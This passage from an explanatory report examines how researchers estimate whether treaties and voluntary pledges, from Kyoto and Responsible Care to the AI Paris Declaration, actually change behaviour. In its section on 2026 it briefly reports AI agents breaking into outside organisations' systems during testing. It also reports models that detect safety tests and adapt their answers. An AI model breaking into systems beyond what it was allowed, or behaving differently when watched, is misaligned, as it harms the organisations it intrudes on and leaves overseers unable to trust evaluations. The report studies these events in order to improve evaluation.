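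Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, found an effect of about that size. Emissions in the ratifying industrialised countries were about 7 per cent below what she estimated they would have been without Kyoto. She used *generalised synthetic control*, which uses countries outside the agreement to estimate the shared influences on emissions, works out how strongly each joiner responded to those influences in the past, and projects its emissions forward. The method also lets researchers estimate one average effect for many joiners. In an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, she said her result differed from those of more pessimistic studies because she judged the countries together, as each had reason to act only if the others did.

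Averaging over many countries makes a small effect easier to detect. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Almer and Winkler also plotted the average for their 15 countries, and it was slightly above the synthetic average.

The choice of countries probably matters more. Almer and Winkler left out eastern Europe, where many targets required no effort because emissions had already collapsed. They suspect that including these countries produced at least part of the reductions found in earlier studies. According to *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, an anonymous conference paper, Maamoun counted Canada as a non-participant because it withdrew in 2011. Canada was missing its target when it left, so leaving it out of the participants makes the agreement look more effective.

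The studies also cover different periods. Almer and Winkler's data run from 1980 to 2010, and Maamoun's from 1995 to 2012, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Almer and Winkler therefore had about twenty years in which to match each country's past, but their data leave out the last two years of the period in which countries had to meet their targets, which Maamoun's include. Any effect might have been largest in those two years.

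The anonymous paper used the same general method as Maamoun on 34 countries with targets. Without further adjustment, Kyoto appeared to have reduced their emissions by 25 per cent of the 1990 level. After adjusting for income per person and democracy, which strongly predict whether a country accepted a target, the estimate was a rise of 1 per cent. The paper concludes that Kyoto did not reduce emissions, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 16 per cent to a rise of 18, which easily includes Maamoun's result.

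| Study | Joiners | Compared with | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, one at a time | Countries without binding targets, or US states | No lasting reduction |
| Maamoun | Ratifying industrialised countries as a group | Countries she counted as non-participants, including Canada | About −7% |
| *Collective Reciprocity* | 34 countries with targets, including Canada | Countries without targets, except the poorest and the main recipients of climate finance | +1% of the 1990 level, with a range of about −16% to +18% |
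| Nguyen and colleagues | Every country that ratified | Countries that had not yet ratified | About −9% |

Kyoto may have reduced emissions by several per cent, but none of these studies establishes that it did. Nearly all rich countries accepted targets, so there were few similar countries outside the agreement to compare them with, and weighting can't fully make up for that.

### When only one or two actors join

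When very few countries join an agreement, researchers often estimate its effect in several ways to make the result more credible. Kovac and Spruk (2025), in *The Economic Dividends of Peace*, used synthetic control and difference-in-differences to study Egypt's 1978 accords with Israel and Jordan's 1994 peace treaty. They estimate that by 2011 Egypt's economy was 64 per cent larger than it would have been without peace, and Jordan's 75 per cent larger. They also ran placebo tests, which they say confirm that the gains were unusual.

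If two estimators agree, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of either one, such as a strange set of weights. But both can be wrong for the same reason. Kovac and Spruk built Egypt's comparison from states that have never normalised relations with Israel, and they discuss Iraq, Libya, Syria and Lebanon among the opponents of normalisation. Several of those states later suffered wars or sanctions. If they weigh heavily in the comparison, both estimators will make Egypt seem to have prospered because of its treaty, when in fact its neighbours declined for other reasons.

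Checking a second outcome can reveal more than using a second estimator. Kovac and Spruk put Jordan's gain in income per person at a little over 20 per cent. For its whole economy to be 75 per cent larger than its comparison's, Jordan must also have had over 40 per cent more people (1.75 divided by 1.2 is about 1.46). Jordan took in many refugees from Iraq after 2003, so much of the growth in its total output probably had little to do with peace with Israel.

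### The second half of 2026

A *common shock* is an event that affects joiners and outsiders at about the same time. Difference-in-differences removes its effect if both groups respond equally. AI developers experienced such a shock less than four months before the Paris Declaration.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its models had breached three organisations during tests and that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal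 controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face signed the Paris Declaration.

Comparing early 2026 with 2027 would count everything the companies did in response to the break-ins as an effect of the agreements. Subtracting the change among non-signatories (difference-in-differences) would remove only part of this error. Non-signatories also reacted. Meta, for example, delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models had broken into other organisations, probably had more to fix. Suppose the incidents alone would raise the average score of the Paris signatories by 7 points and that of non-signatories by 2, and the declaration adds 1 point for signatories.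 A before-and-after comparison would then give an effect of 8 points and difference-in-differences would give 6, while the true effect is 1.

Starting the comparison in October 2026 would avoid counting the first response to the incidents, but it would create other errors. A company is unusually safe while its training is paused, so its score may fall when training resumes, and the declaration would then appear to have done harm. An October start would also miss anything signatories did earlier because they expected an agreement, and Altman was already asking for common testing standards in June.

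The White House accord complicates the comparison further, because Google, Meta and xAI signed it but not the Paris Declaration. Comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both, shows at most what the declaration added to the accord. Microsoft signed only the declaration, so it could in principle help separate the effects of the two agreements, but one company is very little evidence.

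Synthetic control can't solve this either. If Google, Meta and xAI are the only suitable outsiders, a signatory's result can at best rank first of four, which would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Most developers also have only a few years of comparable safety records, too few for reliable weights.

Comparing different kinds of safety work within the same companies would be more informative. The break-ins gave developers an obvious reason to improve how they contain agents and test them for cyberattacks. They gave developers much less reason to test whether their models help with biological weapons, which the Paris Declaration also covers. If signatories expanded their biological testing after November and outsiders did not, the break-ins would be a less likely explanation for the expansion.

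## How can safety be measured when an agreement changes what is reported?

To find out whether the Paris signatories expanded their biological testing, researchers need to know how much each company tested before and after signing. The declaration makes this harder because signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. If a signatory starts publishing tests it used to run privately, it will appear to test more even if it has changed nothing else.

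### Four kinds of outcome

Researchers could measure what companies promise, what they do internally, how their models behave in tests, or how much harm the models cause.

| Outcome | Example | Who can observe it | Relation to safer development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published promises | A safety framework | Anyone | A company may do less than it promises, or more |
| Internal practices | How long a company tests a model before release | The company, its auditors and whistleblowers | This is development itself, though careful procedures can still fail |
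| Tested behaviour | How often a model helps with dangerous requests | Anyone with access to the model | A result of development, but only under test conditions |
| Harm | A cyberattack carried out with a model | Victims and journalists, or sometimes only the company | What safer development should prevent, but users and luck affect it too |

Internal practices are closest to what an agreement on safer development is meant to change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information can't show enough about them. It rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The paper proposes audits with access to confidential information, at four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top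 two levels are not yet feasible.

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on what its developer reports. But a model may behave differently when tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Tests of released models also miss dangers that arise during training or from models that a company uses only internally.

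Harm matters most, but the worst harms are rare. Suppose each of the nine companies that signed in Paris independently had a 28 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. There would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a year without one (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so a single year without a catastrophe can't rule out even a risk this high.

### What twelve companies promised

The most detailed scores measure what companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after making the Seoul commitments. Their 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. A framework scores between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion,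 and phrases such as "may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54 per cent.

Four of the twelve later signed the Paris Declaration: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Their scores average 23 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the other eight. This 6-point gap existed before the declaration, so it is selection bias. Without Cohere, the signatories' average would be 28 per cent.

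Scores like these exist only for companies that have published a framework. Suppose two companies have frameworks that score 30 per cent, and an agreement leads two others to publish frameworks that score 10. The average published score falls from 30 to 20, although no company promises less than before. Counting a missing framework as zero avoids this, because the average across all four companies then rises from 15 to 20.

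Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not match practice. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Other companies may do more than they publish, partly because detailed promises could expose them to legal liability. Public scoring may also encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. (Stelling and most of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a group that also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

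If companies agree to publish safety frameworks, as they did in the Seoul commitments, better framework scores are at most evidence that they complied, not that any of them tested a model more carefully.

### Monitors who became stricter

Human rights researchers have struggled with changes in reporting for decades. They can't observe most torture directly, so they score countries using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Hathaway took her torture ratings from the State Department's reports. On average, such scores barely changed over 35 years.

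*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argues that governments' conduct had improved, but that stricter monitoring had hidden the improvement. Monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse. For example, the torture section of the State Department's report on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. One widely used dataset rates torture there as frequent in 1981, less common in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. The worse rating in 2001 could reflect more torture or just a more thorough report.

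Fariss treated each country's true respect for human rights in a given year as an unknown quantity, θ, which he estimated from 13 measures of abuse. In simplified form, a country gets a good rating on a measure if

θ + chance error > the threshold for a good rating that year

Earlier models assumed fixed thresholds. Fariss let them change from year to year for the eight measures based on annual reports. He kept them fixed for five records of extreme violence, such as genocides and political executions, because researchers update these records when new evidence emerges. If extreme violence becomes rarer while torture ratings stay the same, the estimates will show that the monitors' thresholds have risen.

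With changing thresholds, scores for respect for human rights improved from the late 1970s onwards. Fariss then tested how each version of the scores related to ratifying the Convention against Torture, allowing for democracy, income, population and the previous year's score. Countries that had ratified scored worse than others with fixed thresholds, but better with changing ones. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant (p < 0.004), but the positive association was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p < 0.098).

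If monitoring gets stricter over time, an agreement that improves conduct can appear to worsen it, because more countries have ratified in the later, stricter years. Suppose a country's conduct improves from 50 to 54 points after it ratifies, but monitors now score the same conduct 7 points lower. The recorded score falls from 50 to 47, and ratification appears to have done harm. Comparing countries within the same year removes this error if monitors have become equally strict with all of them.

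Fariss wrote that his regressions were not designed for causal inference, and he did not claim to have shown that the convention works. In a later study, *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017), he found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with better conduct under several ways of measuring it. That makes the positive association more credible, but selection could still explain it.

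The correction depends heavily on the records of extreme violence. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the data on lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they let every measure have a similar influence on the scores, the improvement disappeared. This is a serious objection, because a government can stop massacring people and still torture prisoners. The decline in massacres would then be little evidence of how strict the monitors of torture have become.

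Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, provide some support for Fariss. They used machine learning to analyse the reports and ran an experiment on the coders who turn reports into scores. They found substantial bias in the scores and concluded that it arises when monitors gather and report information, not when coders read the reports. Monitoring therefore seems likely to have changed, but how much improvement this change hid is still uncertain.

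### Ratings of AI companies

The standards used to rate AI companies have also changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much developers disclose about their main models. It covers 13 companies and 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For this edition, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Some of that fall probably comes from these changes, so it doesn't show that developers' disclosure dropped by 18 points.

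Taking part in the index can also raise a company's score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company writing its own report can include facts that outsiders would not find. In 2024, developers disclosed new information through this process on an average of about 17 indicators each.

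The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators fall into six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. An earlier edition had 33 indicators, so a change in a company's grade may partly reflect a change in the index.

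eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on the index's scale of 0 to 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, which ranked first, second and last, were the only companies in the index that later signed the Paris Declaration.

Reviewers relied mostly on public evidence, along with a survey that the institute sent to the companies. None of the three companies with an F answered it, and neither did Alibaba. Their grades may therefore reflect poor practices, a lack of information or both. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. It told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. If Mistral answers the next survey because it promised in Paris to disclose more, its grade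 could rise without any change in how it develops models.

Ratings also differ because they measure different outcomes. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent for their frameworks. AI Lab Watch, whose rating covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. An agreement could improve a company's position in one rating without changing it in the other.

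### More incidents or more reports?

An agreement that requires developers to report incidents can raise the count even if it makes AI safer, because

reported incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Suppose developers have 100 incidents a year and report 20 per cent of them. After an agreement, they have 70 incidents and report 60 per cent. Reports rise from 20 to 42 although incidents have fallen by 30 per cent. Reports may also fall when incidents have not, if developers fear that reporting them will make them look like bad members.

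Researchers can estimate what share of incidents developers report if outsiders also find incidents independently. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. Suppose outsiders find 30 incidents, of which developers had reported 12, or 40 per cent. If developers reported 40 incidents in total, the estimated number of incidents is 100 (40 divided by 0.4). This estimate will be too low if outsiders are more likely to find serious incidents and developers are more likely to report them, which is probably the case.

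Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) show in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* how hard it is to judge companies' conduct from public incident reports. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database and used automated text analysis to look for evidence that companies had complied with EU law and a voluntary American framework. The EU rules included Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them once they are on the market.

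Companies detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and they complied at least partly with Article 72 in 87.5 per cent of these. They did so in 5.3 per cent of the 456 incidents that outsiders detected. This might suggest that an agreement requiring internal monitoring would greatly improve compliance.

Mumtaz and colleagues warn against reading the gap as an effect of monitoring. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways, and the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix privately. A bigger problem is that the researchers used the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence for whether the company had complied with Article 72, so their method itself creates some of the gap. The EU also adopted the Act only in 2024, after many of the incidents. The gap was much smaller under the American framework, at 95.8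 per cent compared with 58.1.

Missing information is also easy to mistake for misconduct. Mumtaz and colleagues had enough evidence to judge compliance in only 8 per cent of the 219 incidents covered by the EU's data protection law. If an agreement led companies to publish more about their incidents, researchers could classify more of them, and recorded compliance could rise or fall even if companies otherwise behaved as before.

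### Which errors matter?

Every measure of safety contains some error. What matters for an estimated effect is whether that error changes differently for joiners and outsiders. If the two groups' true scores would otherwise have followed parallel trends, then

difference-in-differences estimate = true effect + (change in joiners' average error − change in outsiders' average error)

Errors that stay constant cancel out. If a secretive company always scores 10 points too low, the error doesn't affect the estimated change in its conduct. A stricter standard that affects every company equally also cancels out.

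Suppose an agreement has no effect on safety, but joiners begin to disclose more and outsiders don't. If the extra disclosure adds 6 points to joiners' scores on an index, the agreement will appear to have made them 6 points safer. If safety is instead measured by the number of reported incidents, the same disclosure will make the agreement appear harmful. In a related point about human rights, Haschke and Arnon (2020) note in *What Bias?* that a surge of information may affect only some places. Comparing countries in the same year can't remove the error when only some of them disclose more.

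Random errors unrelated to joining usually only make an estimate less precise. Suppose researchers compare nine joiners with nine outsiders, and true changes in safety have a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 9 points. If scoring mistakes add random noise with the same standard deviation, the margin grows to about 13 points. This makes a moderate effect harder to detect, but it doesn't systematically favour joiners or outsiders.

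Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception. Suppose an agreement raises the share of joiners that run a certain test from 40 to 60 per cent, but researchers find evidence for only 70 per cent of those that run it. They will record a rise from 28 to 42 per cent, or 14 points instead of 20. The estimated effect is too small even though the error rate is the same before and after joining.

### Outcomes an evaluator could use now

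For the Paris Declaration, the most useful available measure of safety is probably how released models behave when outsiders test them. Researchers could run the same tests on models that signatories and non-signatories released before and after November 2026. They would need to start soon, because companies withdraw old models. They would also need to check whether newer models recognise the tests, since a model that behaves well only when tested would make its developer look safer than it is.

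Some internal practices leave evidence that outsiders can check. A national testing institute may be able to say whether it received a model before release, and anyone can check whether a model card appeared on launch day. This evidence is narrow, but a company can't improve it just by describing its existing work more fully.

Researchers can use framework scores to study whether an agreement changed what companies promise. They should score the old and new versions of each framework against the same criteria, ideally without telling the scorers which companies joined. They also need to keep copies of each version, since companies don't always explain what they revised.

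Total incident counts are a poor measure of safety while reporting rules are changing. Counts of incidents that victims can detect without the developer's help are better, though there may be too few of these incidents to compare. Grades from successive editions of an index are also unsuitable unless researchers rescore the earlier years by the current method and account for which companies answered the survey.

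None of these outcomes reveals much about what happens inside a company before release. Audits could provide that information, but researchers would also need comparable audits of companies that didn't join.

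## How often have agreements in other fields changed behaviour?

Researchers can't yet estimate the effect of AI agreements well, because the agreements are too new and AI developers' conduct is too hard to measure. They know more about the effects of agreements in other fields. That evidence can't replace evidence about AI, but it gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect.

### Fifty-three treaties

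*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest survey. It is a systematic review, an attempt to find every relevant study by a procedure fixed in advance. The team looked for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and covered 11 databases. The team had published its plan as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. In the medical database MEDLINE, for example, they searched for words such as "treaty" and "protocol" combined with words such as "counterfactual" and "empirical".

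The searches produced 24,096 records, of which 224 were studies that estimated a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these studies reported results in enough detail to combine, and they contained 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted every result to a common scale, the z-statistic:

z = estimated effect / standard error

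The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when z is above about 2 or below about −2.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty, including an increase in child labour.

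A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. Suppose one study finds that a trade treaty raised exports by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25, and another that a security treaty cut arms purchases by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 8. The trade treaty has a z of 4 and the security treaty only 1.25, although its estimated effect is ten times larger. Trade studies can often use records for thousands of pairs of countries, so better data may explain part of the contrast between fields. It is safer to read the finding that most treaties "failed" as meaning that researchers have not detected their success.

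### What pooling leaves in

Hoffman and colleagues judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias. Simmons had written that almost every study of treaty effects has serious selection problems, and it is hard to see how both could be right. Reviewers rate bias with a checklist. ROBINS-I, a common one for studies without random assignment, covers seven kinds of bias, including confounding, according to *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*. A reviewer who accepts that adjusting for measured characteristics removes confounding will rate many studies leniently. The long dispute over the IMF's Article VIII shows how much confounding can remain after such adjustment.

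Combining studies doesn't remove a bias that they share, because

average estimate = average true effect + average selection bias + average chance error

Only the last term shrinks as studies accumulate. Suppose that no treaty has any effect, that selection adds 6 points to every estimate, and that each study has a standard error of 10 points. One study would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so its readers would stay unsure. The average of 100 independent studies would have a margin of about 2 points, so its readers would confidently mistake selection for a treaty effect of about 6 points.

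This problem could make some treaties in the review look better than they are and others worse. Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties, reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries. Freer trade might do both by raising incomes. But Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks found that membership of the agreement's successor, the WTO, often appeared to affect outcomes it had little to do with. Countries that join may already be growing richer and more open.

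Nearly every country ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child within a few years of its adoption in 1989, which leaves hardly any outsiders for comparison. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the review, said that the convention was associated with lower human rights ratings from Amnesty International. If Fariss is right that monitors became stricter over the same decades, the ratings would have fallen even if conduct had stayed the same. Stricter monitoring wouldn't explain the rise in child labour, however. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. If so, some of the apparent harm is selection bias.

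### Does enforcement make the difference?

The team also compared treaties by design. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body were associated with larger effects. The other three mechanisms they examined, procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency, were not. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without enforcement.

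Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. This matters for AI because current AI agreements rely almost entirely on transparency and oversight.

There are reasons to believe them. Downs and colleagues had predicted that states unable to punish each other would write shallow treaties with little effect. Before seeing the results, the team had also planned to examine enforcement. Selection alone probably wouldn't have produced this pattern. Complaint procedures also keep out governments that expect to violate a treaty, as Hathaway's figures on Article 21 of the torture convention show, so selection should have made treaties with complaint procedures look effective too.

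Still, the evidence is thin. If none of the four mechanisms mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁴). Governments may also allow enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. The finding is a good reason to try enforcement in an AI agreement, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much enforcement would help.

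Selection could more easily explain two other results. Treaties negotiated in small groups seemed to work better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it, but Poirier also told Nautilus that members of small groups may already be like-minded. Effects also looked larger when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force. The team attributes this to negotiation changing governments' attitudes. Von Stein's finding that countries removed payment restrictions before accepting Article VIII suggests another explanation, since screening would also produce an improvement around signature.

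### The chemical industry's pledge

Most AI developers' promises are closer to voluntary industry programmes than to treaties. Other industries have set up such programmes when the public stopped trusting them. American chemical companies launched one of the best known, Responsible Care, in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

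*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The programme did not require anyone outside the company to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments have much the same structure, since AI developers write their own safety frameworks and report on themselves.

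Economists expect such a design to cause problems, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) groups into three kinds. *Adverse selection* means poor performers join to hide among good ones. *Moral hazard* means members make less effort once they have the label, because nobody can see whether they are doing the work. *Free riding* means companies benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the effort to others.

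King and Lenox had unusually good data to look for these problems, because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government each year. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

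Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than other companies. They worked in more polluting branches of the industry and also polluted more than similar companies in the same branch. A simple comparison of emissions would therefore have made the programme look harmful from its first day.

Comparing rates of improvement avoids that mistake. After controlling for size, starting emissions and other characteristics, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch. When they also controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That second test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore claimed only that the programme had not made members improve faster.

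The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half over the period. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that emissions had fallen mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, an industry representative defended the programme by citing its formal recognition at the World Summit on Sustainable Development.

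King and Lenox tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of how fast members and non-members improved before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members cut emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than in the late 1980s, while members cut them about 2 points a year faster. The gap is 9 points, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 17.

An existing trend can easily make a voluntary programme look successful. In an invented example, emissions fall by 8 per cent a year whether or not anyone joins a programme. The programme starts in 1991 but measures progress from 1988, because good records begin then. By 1995, its members can report a cut of 44 per cent (1 − 0.92⁷), half of which came before the programme began. A study that compares the 1988 and 1995 totals will make the programme look effective, but a later one that accounts for the trend will find no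 effect.

The chemical study has weaknesses too. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier. If they had overstated their early emissions, they would also have had fewer easy improvements left. Three years of data before 1990 is a short record for judging a trend. King and Lenox also suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. In their comparison, this benefit would count against the programme.

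They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators set up to police themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice showed the regulator its own assessments of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This is a single case with no estimate of what would have happened without the institute, but it fits the review's finding on enforcement.

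The chemical industry later added outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report found his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, too early to show whether the reformed version worked better.

### Armed groups that signed a landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, but only states can join it. Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, therefore invites rebel groups to sign a similar pledge, called a deed of commitment. Signatories agree to stop using mines, help clear them and accept verification visits. By the end of 2014, 50 groups from 10 countries had signed.

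These groups might have promised only what they were already doing. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, for example, had stopped using landmines before it signed. But Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used mines, which would make signatories look worse than other groups.

In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied governments and the groups fighting them in places where Geneva Call worked, up to 2009. They first ran an ordinary regression for mine use, then used a model similar to von Stein's, with separate equations for the government's signature, the group's signature and mine use.

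The table below converts their estimates into probabilities for a government or group that would have had a 50 per cent chance of using mines in a given year if it had not signed.

| Agreement | Ordinary regression | Allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa treaty (governments) | 26% (range 14–42%) | 29% (range 8–62%) |
| Geneva Call deed (armed groups) | 52% (range 29–74%) | 16% (range 3–46%) |

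The deed appears to have no effect in the ordinary regression, but a large one once the model allows for selection, because groups with unmeasured reasons to sign also tended to have unmeasured reasons to use mines. If that is right, the deed constrained its signatories, and the ordinary regression missed this because the groups that signed were difficult cases. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that rebel groups may care more about a signature because they have few other chances of international recognition, or may be more vulnerable to monitoring.

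They also report that the Ottawa treaty's effect on governments disappears once they allow for selection, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. The estimate barely changed, from 26 to 29 per cent, but the range around it became much wider, so the treaty may have worked about as well as it first seemed to, or not at all.

The result for armed groups is also weaker than it looks. Only a handful of groups in the data signed, and the measure of mine use includes roadside bombs set off by remote control. The equation for signing includes whether a group had already signed by the previous year. Since no group withdrew, an earlier signature perfectly predicts a current one, the kind of fault Simmons and Hopkins found in von Stein's model. Groups can also give up mines without signing. The Colombian rebel group FARC refused to sign Geneva Call's deed for years, then began removing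 mines in 2015 as part of peace talks.

### A starting estimate for AI

These results suggest an initial estimate close to zero for the effect of a voluntary AI pledge under which companies report their own compliance. Responsible Care, the nearest parallel, shows no sign of having made its members improve faster. For an agreement with outside inspection and real penalties, a moderately positive initial estimate seems reasonable. The Geneva Call study is a reason not to start at exactly zero even for weak agreements, since signatories who badly want recognition may keep promises that nobody can enforce.

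Researchers can combine a starting estimate with new evidence by giving each a weight, w, equal to one divided by the square of its standard error:

combined estimate = (w₁ × starting estimate + w₂ × new estimate) / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose researchers use evidence from chemical companies and rebel groups to estimate that an AI agreement will add 2 points to its members' safety scores, with a standard error of 4. A first study of AI developers then finds an effect of 10 points, with a standard error of 8. The starting estimate gets four times the weight of the study's, so the combined estimate is 3.6 points. If the researchers considered chemical companies and rebel groups a poor guide to AI and doubled the starting estimate's standard error to 8, the combined estimate would be 6 points.

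There are good reasons to use the larger standard error. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, while only sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments. An average over many chemical companies is weak evidence of how any one of them behaved, and the effect of an AI agreement may depend on two or three developers. A small membership could also make an agreement more effective, as it may have done in the nuclear industry, because each member can watch the others.

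Rapid technical change in AI also makes old results a worse guide. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals from 1987 to 1996, and the chemicals' toxicity did not change. But a safety test that was demanding when a developer promised to run it may be trivial for the models it builds two years later. A pledge could therefore change behaviour at first and later have no effect, even if everyone kept it.

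The most important difference is probably how easily behaviour can be observed. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. Emissions reports show what a chemical plant releases, but no comparable public record shows how carefully AI developers work. This makes it easier for developers to sign a pledge and ignore it, which is a reason for a lower starting estimate. It also means that new studies will have large standard errors and little weight, so an error in the starting estimate could go uncorrected for years.

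## Have AI companies' commitments changed what they do?

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, so researchers can now study these companies' records as well as those of chemical companies and rebel groups. Researchers can tell fairly well which promises AI companies kept, but they know much less about what the companies would have done if they hadn't made them.

### Promises to the White House

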